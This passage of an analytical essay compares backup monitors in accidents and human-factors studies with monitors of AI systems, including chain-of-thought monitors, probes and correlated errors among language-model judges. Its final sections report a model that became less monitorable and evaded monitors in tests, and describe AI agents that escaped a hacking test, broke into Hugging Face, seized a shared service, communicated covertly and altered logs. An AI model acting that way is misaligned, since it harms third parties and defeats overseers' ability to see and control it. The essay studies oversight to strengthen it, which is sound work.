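The distortion can be large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 primary monitors fail silently while their backups still work, and that 50 overseers ignore the backup. Half of those 50 have an accident, compared with one of the 950 who use it. Investigators would then find an ignored backup in 25 of the 26 accidents, or 96%, although only 5% of the overseers ignored one. They could correctly conclude from the accidents that ignoring a backup is dangerous, but they would learn almost nothing about how common it is.

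These six cases also became famous partly because their backups make good stories, so the proportions in the table don't by themselves show how often people make each kind of mistake. We can't infer that people are three times as likely to doubt too much as to believe too much just because they disregarded three correct backups and believed one false one.

Similar failures that ended safely offer a partial control. In September 1977, the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* describes the same misleading combination of falling pressure and a rising water level, and the same mistaken interference with the emergency cooling. But someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences.

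Davis-Besse shows that misreading the level was not unique to one badly prepared crew. It is weaker evidence on whether its operators used their backups better than the crew at Three Mile Island. They shut off the leak about two hours sooner, but their reactor was running at 9% of full power, compared with 97% at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. So the safe ending was partly due to the low power, and a backup could have contributed only by helping the operators close the valve earlier.

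Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with this manufacturer's reactors before the accident. One disaster in about ten such failures suggests that operators usually stopped the leak in time or that conditions usually made it less dangerous. To tell which, one would need to know how long each valve stayed open and what made someone close it.

Airspeed failures allow a similar comparison. The BEA reviewed comparable flights that lost their airspeed readings and landed safely, and Europe's aviation regulator had analysed earlier cases of iced probes without ordering airlines to replace the probes. Losing the readings was therefore not enough to cause a crash, so the flights must have differed in something else, such as how the crew handled the aircraft afterwards. This supports the BEA's emphasis on the control inputs that destabilised flight 447.

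The safe flights are a weaker control for trust in the stall warning. If an aircraft never came close to a stall, a crew that ignored a warning would land as safely as one that followed it, and their luck could be mistaken for good judgement of the backup. Flight 447 should instead be compared with flights whose crews heard a true stall warning after losing their airspeed readings. If most of those crews lowered the nose, flight 447 was unusual, but if most ignored the warning and still landed safely, ignoring it was common and flight 447 was the case where doing so contributed to a crash.

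The earlier times the gauge stuck at Buncefield serve as a comparison, because none of them led to a disaster like the one in December. They may have taught the staff that a stuck gauge was a nuisance rather than a danger, much as participants in the picture-recognition experiment lost less trust in an aid when its bad advice did no harm.

### What investigators know that operators did not

An investigator who already knows that the relief valve was open can pick out the readings that indicated it. Listed in order, the hot pipe, the flooded sump and the shaking pumps look like an obvious pattern. The operators encountered these signs among more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes, in a control room where, according to one shift supervisor, at least 52 alarms were always lit. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind. The operators also saw the water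 level rising, which a list of missed clues leaves out because it was misleading.

Investigators have disagreed about how much to blame the operators for this. The Kemeny Commission reported that other inquiries into Three Mile Island named "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but argued that this did not explain why they turned it down. It pointed to poor training, confusing procedures, an unsuitable control room and the manufacturer's failure to pass on its engineer's warning about Davis-Besse.

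NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body that set reliability standards for North American power grids, likewise rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and places responsibility on the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. That is reasonable for deciding who should fix the problem. But the alarm processor's failure, and the fact that the operators didn't know about it, matter a great deal when judging whether they weighed their evidence well.

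Testimony can also be unreliable because witnesses may remember events in ways that justify their actions. Zewe explained his reasoning about the pipe after he knew that the valve had been open, when he had good reason to remember his doubts as sensible. The Royal Majesty's officers had reason to remember comparing their instruments. Such accounts are the best evidence available about trust in these accidents, but an experimenter measuring trust would ask participants before they learned the answer.

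A fairer test of an operator's judgement uses only what the operator could have known: how often the backup gave the same reading on ordinary days, whether the primary's fault could have affected the backup, and what the operator would have lost by acting. By that test, the Aeroperú crew's trust in the controller is easy to excuse unless their training had covered where the tower's altitude figures came from. The Royal Majesty's officers are harder to excuse, because they had more than a day to compare two instruments on their own bridge, which would have taken a few minutes.

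The test gives a mixed result at Three Mile Island. The pipe's record gave operators a reason to doubt that 200°F meant the relief valve was open. But they did not need to be sure it was open before closing the block valve. The plant's own procedure called for closing the block valve at 130°F, which suggests that whoever wrote it thought closing it needlessly would do little harm. If leaving an open relief valve alone was 99 times as bad as closing the block valve needlessly, the operators should have closed the block valve if there was more than a 1% chance that the relief valve was open.

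The operators closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m. One of them, Edward Frederick, told the Commission in one account that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested it, and in another that the crew could think of nothing else to try. If the second account is right, they stopped the leak without ever having believed the pipe's temperature reading.

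## Which displays, training and procedures help?

Some remedies spare people a judgement they might get wrong, while others try to improve that judgement. The procedure for a hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island was of the first kind. If the operators had followed it and closed the block valve, they would have stopped the leak within minutes, whether or not they believed that the relief valve was open. Remedies of the second kind may help an overseer notice that the primary has failed, work out what the failure affects, or give the backup the right weight. A remedy that helps with one of these may do nothing for the others.

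Researchers have mostly tested remedies on people working with one imperfect alarm or aid, and seldom on people whose primary monitor has just failed.

### Marking a reading as invalid

The simplest change to a display is to flag a failed reading or remove it. A flag helps the pilot notice the failure, and removing the reading keeps the pilot from following it by mistake. The Bonanza and Cessna results hint that flags help, but the aircraft and failures in those comparisons also differed in other ways. The flag also has to be where the pilot will see it, unlike the dim warning light in the Archer.

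Removing an alarm is riskier than removing a reading because a silenced alarm, unlike a blank dial, looks normal. On Air France flight 447, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid at very low measured speeds, which silenced the stall warning. Designers could add a separate light that means "no data".

A display can also show where each reading comes from. If the controller's screen had shown that the Aeroperú aircraft was transmitting its own altitude reading, the controller could have warned the crew not to use that reading to check their altimeter. Unlike a flag on one instrument, a label like this helps people work out which readings share a fault.

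### Stating how reliable a monitor is

Designers can also display a monitor's reliability, but the choice of figure matters. In *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), 60 participants at the University of Michigan kept a drifting circle on a crosshair while searching drone photographs for people. They could see the display for only one task at a time. A detector warned them when it found a person, and it was right 74% of the time in one block of trials and 90% in the other.

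One group learned how often the detector was right overall. Another learned its predictive values, which are how often an alarm is real and how often silence is correct. The third group learned its hit rate (how often it sounds an alarm when there is a threat) and its correct rejection rate (how often it stays silent when there is no threat). To work out from those two rates whether an alarm or silence is likely to be correct, a person needs Bayes' rule and an estimate of how common threats are, whereas the predictive values give those probabilities directly.

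The table shows how often participants accepted the detector's silence without looking at the photographs, and their average score out of 15 on both tasks.

| Figures given | Silence accepted, 74% detector | Silence accepted, 90% detector | Score, 74% detector | Score, 90% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
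| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

The participants who received hit and correct rejection rates scored lowest because they kept leaving the tracking task to check. The type of figures did not significantly affect trust, compliance with alarms or how well people found threats. Every group received some figures, so the experiment can't show whether predictive values are better than no information.

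Du and colleagues consider reliance ideal when its rate equals the predictive value. On their view, if silence is correct 92% of the time, people should accept 92% of silences. This is the same matching mistake that people make with alarms. People should check either every silence or none, depending on how much they lose by checking. A correct answer was worth five points, so checking a silence that was 92% likely to be correct could gain at most about 0.4 points on average. If a check lowered the tracking score by more than that, participants should have accepted every silence.

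Another weakness of predictive values is that a backup monitor's values can change when the primary fails. In the pressure vessel example, the alarm's silence is correct 99.4% of the time on an ordinary day, but that figure can drop to 91% after the gauge fails. A fixed label showing 99.4% would then mislead the operator when the alarm mattered most. The display would have to recalculate the figure after the failure, using an estimate of how often the two devices fail together.

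Stating a false alarm rate can raise trust without improving decisions. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*) had 70 people look for mines in sonar images with help from a system that was right 83% of the time. It gave false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images in one block and 24% in another. The half of the participants who were told the rate trusted the system more, and their readiness to report a mine changed less when the rate changed, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects.

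Participants in both groups also gained nothing from the system. They were right 84% of the time in their second block without it, and 81% or 82% of the time with it. Someone who combined two sources this accurate in the best possible way could be right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent.

### Alarms with more than two levels

A graded alarm shows how reliable an alert is in the signal itself. It might show green when all seems well, yellow for a possible problem and red for a likely one. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded alarms with ordinary ones. Participants trusted the graded alarms more, complied with them more, and did better at handling alerts and a second task. They did best when they could also check the alerts against the raw data.

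The graded system helped because participants treated its red alarms and yellow warnings differently. When all alarms were of one ordinary kind, 43% were real and participants responded to about 70%. With the graded system, 88% of red alarms were real and participants responded to 99% of them, while 29% of yellow warnings were real and participants responded to 31%. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) report these figures in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* and then test whether a fourth level helps.

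In their experiment, 44 students decided whether to repair containers in a simulated chemical plant and could not check the alerts. Each system gave 68 alerts for every 100 containers. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the number of alerts people answered at each level and the share that were real.

| Alarm system | Alerts answered | Needless repairs | Faulty containers ignored after an alert |
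|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 38 of 68 | 22 | 13 |
| Three levels | 28 of 68 | 10 | 12 |
| Four levels | 29 of 68 | 9 | 9 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with three warning levels than with two, and fewer still with four. This was because they made fewer needless repairs; the number of faults they missed did not fall significantly. With three levels, students ignored 40 of the 52 yellow warnings, including those for many of the faulty containers.

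Ignoring those warnings was sensible in the experiment because a missed fault and a needless repair were equally bad, so repairing made sense only if the chance of a fault was above 50%. If a miss were 15 times as bad as a needless repair, as in one version of the pressure vessel, the threshold would be about 6%, and the students should have acted on every yellow warning. An operator who had learned to treat yellow warnings as harmless could then make a serious mistake.

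It is also unclear whether the extra levels caused the improvement. Students with four levels answered only one of the 34 lowest-level warnings, in effect treating them as no warning. Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three levels over two in a traffic alarm for pilots.

### Explaining what the automation is doing

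In this research, a display is more transparent when it shows more of the automation's state and reasoning. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants managed uncrewed vehicles by accepting or rejecting automated advice. With a more transparent display, they made more accurate decisions, took less time and reported a lower workload.

The experiment also tested messages, shown when a participant's trust seemed inappropriate, that told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not improve accuracy, with or without the more transparent display. Perhaps general advice to be careful helps little because it doesn't identify which reading is doubtful.

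*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 US Army aviators who handled several tasks at once while automation took over some of the work. Transparent displays, which showed the automation's state and reasons, increased the aviators' workload and worsened their understanding of the situation. Trust did not rise significantly.

The aviators may have been too busy to benefit from the explanations, which they had to read in addition to their other tasks. In the vehicle experiment, judging the advice was the main job, so an explanation was directly useful. If so, explanations may help least in an emergency, when the overseer is busiest. Vogl and colleagues suggest showing explanations only on demand or in selected phases of flight.

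In the experiment, the aviators' reliance was also better calibrated when they could choose whether to hand a task to the automation. This could be a reason to let pilots decide when to switch from a failed display to its backup. But an automatic switch would help a pilot who hadn't noticed the failure, and the experiment did not test that situation.

### Letting the aid fail in training

In most of these experiments, participants read or heard about unreliability, but experiencing it can have a stronger effect. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on the same kind of simulated spacecraft life-support system that Reichenbach and colleagues used later. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults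 during training.

In the main session, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had experienced misses in training, 18% overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of those who had only received the warning. The groups were small (18% was two students), but the difference is too large to be due to chance. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 18% and 22% overlooked it. The students who had only been warned seem to have learned from the first miss, but in a real plant that miss could cause an accident.

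The trained students also checked the system more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. However, they were no more careful about its diagnoses. When the aid later named the wrong fault, 74% of all students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Wrong diagnoses in training made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them check more while the aid was silent. Training seems to teach people to doubt the kind of signal they have seen fail. An operator who has practised only with false alarms may still trust the silence of an alarm that has failed, so training needs to include both false alarms and missed ones.

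*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own check of the evidence. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). The tendency was weaker among people who had already seen the aid fail. These results are consistent if training makes the error less common but does not eliminate it.

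People also need to practise using the backup. Manzey and colleagues gave 56 students one of three aids or none. Students whose aid diagnosed faults and carried out the repairs had trouble going back to manual control when it failed, but students whose aids left the repairs to them did not. An operator who never uses the backup while the primary works may have similar trouble. It is unclear how much practice is enough.

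### Making the practice less predictable

Because instructors usually announce a failure, pilots get little practice at noticing one or finding the faulty instrument. Landman (2019), in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, found that surprise affects even skills pilots have just refreshed. Twenty pilots practised recovering from an upset, in which an aircraft tips into a dangerous position. They then followed the recovery procedure less closely when an upset came without warning.

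Landman and her colleagues also tested whether less predictable practice helps. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. Ten of them knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing and the wind varied from run to run. The other ten practised the same types of failure in a predictable order and knew what would happen and how to respond.

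All the pilots then faced a new combination of failures, in which one engine lost power during take-off and the rudder lost most of its effect later in the flight. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in flight. The test came soon after the practice, so it is not known how long the benefit would last.

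Another test in the same session more closely resembled the failure of a primary monitor. After take-off, the displayed airspeed fell a further knot below the true speed every second. The displayed pitch, vertical speed and ground speed were still correct and could have revealed the error. The pilots with unpredictable practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem, compared with 136 seconds for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. One pilot never identified it.

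Unpredictable practice helped pilots apply what they had learned about engines and rudders to a new situation, but it did not clearly improve their ability to detect a false reading. Pilots may need to practise with misleading instruments to learn this skill.

The delay was long in both groups. If the error kept growing at the same rate, the display was wrong by about 120 knots after two minutes, and pilots were supposed to fly at 130 knots.

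### Acting before the diagnosis is complete

Procedures for unreliable airspeed have pilots set a pitch angle and engine thrust known to give a safe speed before they look for the cause. This works without a trustworthy speed reading because pitch and thrust largely determine the speed of an aircraft of a given weight in steady flight. Landman left checklists out of the airspeed test, so the test doesn't show how much this procedure would have helped.

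The pilot still has to notice that the airspeed reading is wrong and remember to use the procedure. The Air France crew recognised within seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings but did not carry out the checklist. The pilot also needs a working attitude indicator to set the pitch. A blocked pitot tube doesn't affect that instrument, but the procedure would be dangerous if the same fault had disabled both the airspeed and attitude indicators.

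A more general checklist can help with decisions but may slow the response. Landman taught 12 airline pilots to relax for a moment, call out the basic flight readings, suggest what might be wrong and make a plan. Another 12 trained without the checklist. In four surprising scenarios, the pilots with the checklist made better decisions but responded worse in the first moments, and some began the checklist when they should have been controlling the aircraft. An airline tried a simpler method, in which pilots slowly turned their heads across the instruments towards their colleague, but it had little effect because few pilots used it.

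Covering a failed instrument removes the temptation to follow it, but the pilot must first work out which one has failed. A pilot who covers the wrong one loses a good instrument. The Archer and Bonanza flights don't show how much covering helps, because the pilots chose whether to cover the instrument.

Scheduled comparisons help people notice when two monitors disagree, because they don't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. If the Royal Majesty drifted steadily, officers who plotted both the GPS and Loran-C positions every four hours would have found a gap of about two miles at the first comparison and four at the next. Writing the positions down helps because a growing gap is easier to recognise than a single small disagreement.

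Regular tests limit how long a backup can be broken without anyone knowing. Suppose an alarm fails silently once in ten years on average, and staff repair it as soon as a test reveals the fault. If they test it every year, each failure goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the alarm is out of action about 5% of the time. Testing it every month reduces that to about 0.4%. This works only if the test covers everything the alarm depends on and doesn't leave the alarm disabled, as it could at Buncefield.

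### When another monitor makes people check less

Adding another monitor to make a system safer may lead people to check less themselves. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that extra guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, partly because each guard may leave the watching to others. Similarly, in the life-support experiment, students whose alarm had never failed checked the system less often. Adding a second person may not solve the problem either, because Parasuraman and Manzey report automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

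Whether the extra monitor is still worthwhile depends on how much it catches. Suppose an operator checking the readings alone catches 80% of problems and misses 20%. Adding an independent alarm that catches 90% would reduce the misses to 2% if the operator kept checking as before. If the operator checked less and caught only 40%, together they would miss 6%, still far less than the 20% missed without the alarm.

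The result changes if a shared fault often disables the alarm. With the 30% chance of a blocked pipe in the earlier example, the alarm catches only 63% of trouble. If the operator relaxed and caught only 40%, the operator and alarm together would miss 22% of trouble, more than the 20% the operator missed alone. If the operator kept checking as before, together they would miss about 7%. An extra monitor is therefore most likely to do harm when people believe it is independent but it isn't.

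### What an extra warning costs

A fault detector with its own alarm could help people notice that the primary has failed. Suppose the primary fails silently on one shift in 1,000, and the detector catches 95% of these failures but gives a false alarm on 1% of the other shifts. Over 1,000 shifts, the detector will give about 11 alarms, and about ten of them will be false. A higher alarm threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more failures.

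Wickens and Colcombe argue that extra false alarms can be justified because systems that miss problems have serious consequences. But false alarms may also change what people do when the alarm is silent. In Wiczorek and Meyer, *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, people whose systems often gave false alarms checked more after both alarms and silence when the risk was high. This takes time from other tasks, but it may also help them find problems that the alarm missed.

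The harm from a fault detector's false alarm depends on what the operator does next. An operator who responds to an alarm by switching to a less accurate backup will abandon a working primary about 10 times out of 11. If the operator first tests the primary or compares it with an independent reading, a false alarm wastes only the time the check takes.

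## Do the monitors of an AI system back each other up?

A cockpit's instruments measure different physical quantities, such as air pressure and the earth's magnetism, but most monitors of an AI system use the activity of the same learned model. Many are also learned models themselves. A monitor can therefore share a weakness with the other monitors or with the model it checks.

### What watches a learned model

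Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which can run programs and use websites as well as write text. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test instead. Several kinds of monitor might catch this.

One kind of monitor reads the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes out as it works. This monitor is usually another language model, and it might find a plan to delete the test. A monitor that reads only the agent's actions would see the command that deleted the file. Classifiers, which sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, check the model's inputs and outputs. They can stop someone who asks for help with an attack, but here the request was harmless, and the agent's last message might only report that no tests are failing.

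An activation probe is a small statistical model that looks for a pattern in a language model's activations, the large sets of numbers the model computes as it works, rather than in text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested probes that pick out conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. Given one such conversation and one ordinary one, the probes would rank them correctly more than 91% of the time on average. Medium-sized language models did about as well but needed much more computation.

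People can also read the records, but there are far too many to read all of them, so reviewers mostly see what an automated monitor has flagged.

When an AI agent exceeds its instructions, the closest thing to a primary monitor is the one that reads its chain of thought, usually along with its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, describes this kind of monitoring for all of the company's internal use of the model. The possible backups resemble those in a cockpit. A second language model reading the same record is close to an identical spare, while a probe is like a different sensor. A network alarm or a crashed server is an indirect sign that an agent is doing something unusual, and a human reviewer is like another person in the cockpit.

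The action record can be a backup only if a monitor reads it separately from the reasoning. When a monitor reads both together, a plausible explanation may change how it judges the actions. On one set of hard cases in *A False Average* (2026), a monitor that read the reasoning scored 0.62, while one that saw only the actions scored 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reviews direct comparisons between probes and monitors that read text, and calls the results mixed. Probes did as well or better on many tasks, but access to a model's internals didn't help an AI agent that audits other models. For choosing a backup, it would be more useful to measure how often a probe catches the cases that the text monitor misses. A probe with a lower overall score could still be the better backup if it fails on different cases.

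Whether one monitor can back up another also depends on how a company connects them. The 2025 study of probes recommends using them as a first check that takes little compute and passes suspicious cases to a monitor that takes more. The second monitor then isn't a backup, because it never receives the cases the first one missed. Suppose each monitor catches 90% of trouble and their errors are independent. If the second examines only what the first has flagged, together they catch 81%. If both examine everything and either can raise an alarm, they catch 99%, though with more false alarms. Human review has the same weakness if it starts only after an automated monitor flags a case.

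### The primary monitor has become less informative

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). It called reading models' reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the case. Today's models reason in ordinary language, so a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave. Earlier work had also found that models can't solve some hard tasks without writing their reasoning down, which makes it difficult to hide their reasoning on those tasks.

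The opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning is fragile because nothing guarantees that the reasoning will stay readable. Developers could lose it by changing what they reward in training, or by adopting a design in which more of the reasoning happens in the activations instead of in text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists what developers would have to show to argue that a system is safe because they can read its reasoning. The reasoning would have to stay readable, or another model would have to translate it. Developers would also need evidence that the model could not cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down.

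By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease". Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors, mostly in tests where OpenAI had told it to try. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text.

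As with the pressure alarm on a pipe that might be blocked, the loss weakens the monitor's silence as evidence more than it weakens its alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor used to catch 90% of serious misbehaviour and now catches 60%, while still flagging 1% of harmless work. The likelihood ratio of an alarm falls only from 90 to 60, but that of silence rises from 0.10 to 0.40.

This complicates one of OpenAI's more encouraging results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour would explain that, and OpenAI reports other tests in which Astra kept to its limits more reliably. But the count would also halve, with no improvement in behaviour, if the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's. We can't tell from the number of flags which explanation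 is right without an estimate of how much the monitor misses with each model.

The cause of the lost monitorability is also disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a design called recurrent depth, which leaves part of its reasoning outside ordinary language, and that several OpenAI researchers accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI claims the loss has little or nothing to do with the design, and questions that claim. The answer affects which backup would help. If some of the reasoning no longer appears in the text, a better reader of the text can't recover it, but a probe at least examines the model's internal activity, where that reasoning now happens. If the loss comes from training, different training might reverse it.

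OpenAI calls alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend, the "primary lever" and monitoring "an additional layer of protection". Alignment isn't a monitor, because it doesn't show anyone what the model is doing. But monitoring matters most when alignment has failed, and the same training shapes both the model's behaviour and the chain of thought that the monitor reads. A single flaw in training could therefore make the model behave worse and make that behaviour harder to see. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

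### Language models share many of their mistakes

A company that worries about its monitor can add a second one built on another company's model. This helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models both got a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, the average was 60%, compared with 33%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes even when their companies and designs were different.

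Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong one more often than by chance. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong on the same question, which someone choosing a backup would want to know.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that includes the questions models get right. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right on 81% of questions. The measure, called CAPA, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

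CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher scores mean they make more similar mistakes. Observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities the models give each answer, so two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this.

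Nine models also marked other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One passed 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family but only 67% of those from a more capable model in another family. A monitor that resembles the model it watches might likewise approve mistakes it would have made itself. The study shows a correlation but doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher marks, and it measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

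Later studies measured how much a panel of models is worth. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five models with two sets of instructions each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 that they always occur together. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

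effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

By this measure, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were much more accurate, choosing correctly about 92% of the time on 400 pairs of responses. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies made little difference. Among the six leading models in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

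A panel of AI models can still be wrong fairly often when it is unanimous. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, most of them older, on whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single model matched or beat the panel on every set of questions. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct and included many questions on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

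These models were answering questions or judging responses. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) instead studied models used as monitors and found that their scores had an average correlation of about 0.18 among weak monitors and 0.58 among competent ones from different model families. Competent monitors should agree more because they are more often right, so part of the higher correlation is harmless.

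### What shared mistakes do to a backup

For two monitors with the same error rate, the correlation between their errors corresponds to β in the beta-factor model. If each is wrong 8% of the time and the correlation is 0.56, the backup is wrong in about 60% of the cases where the primary is wrong, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

A weaker model's errors may be more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small ones that were right about 66% of the time. The table uses these averages to estimate what three different backups would add to a primary that is right on 920 of 1,000 decisions.

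| Backup | Primary's 80 errors that the backup gets right | Primary's 920 correct decisions that the backup gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 32 | 32 |
| A small model | 44 | 304 |
| An equally accurate model with independent errors | 74 | 74 |

The small model catches more of the primary's errors than the other leading model, but it also flags a third of the primary's correct decisions as wrong. It is right in only about 13% of its disagreements with the primary. The other leading model is right in half of its disagreements but catches only 40% of the primary's errors. No company can simply buy the independent model, and neither of these two comes close to it.

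Mixing small and leading models in a panel has the same trade-off. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate, at 93.3%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software written by AI agents. Combining different models reduces failures, but in one study the gain was less than half of what would be expected if the models failed independently.

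The best backup depends on how the primary fails. If the primary goes offline, its mistakes no longer matter, and the best backup is the most accurate monitor that the outage hasn't also stopped. If the primary is running but missing things, a backup with the same blind spots will mostly agree with it, which may make people more confident in a wrong answer. A monitor that uses different information, such as a probe or a network alarm, is then more likely to help than another model reading the same text. But its errors aren't necessarily independent of the primary's, since an agent that does nothing unusual on the network won't set off a network alarm.

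### Which signals people acted on in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test of their hacking ability and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident shows that several signals reached its staff before and after the break-in.

| Date | Signal | What people did |
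|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Staff saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no action at the time |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared software service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and revoked their access, then resumed tests on 7 July |
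| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by accounts on the internal network | Staff investigated and stopped the tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. But staff did investigate the 27 June alert and correctly identified its source. A test of hacking ability is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking, so a network alarm during one is weaker evidence of trouble than it would be elsewhere. Staff knew that the scanning came from the test, but that didn't show it was staying inside the test. As with the hot pipe at Three Mile Island, a partly sound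 explanation made the signal seem less serious.

On 5 July, staff responded to the damage they could see by repairing the service and blocking the routes the agents had used. According to OpenAI, those leading the response did not yet understand the significance of the messages that agents were sending each other. The agents found a new route within days.

None of the alerts in the table came from a monitor of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had such monitors but had concentrated them on its staff's use of coding agents, not on research tests like this one. The reasoning was still recorded. METR, which tests AI models, drew on about 1,300 records of agents' work with their original reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files, for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack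 was outside their task. Like the Royal Majesty's second receiver, the reasoning was a useful source that nobody was checking.

METR also found that agents had altered about 7% of the records it assessed, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read. There was too much material for people to check directly, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Its human reviewers therefore weren't fully independent of the models' mistakes.

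On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. This match finally connected the two companies' investigations, and it was strong evidence because each company had collected its half independently.

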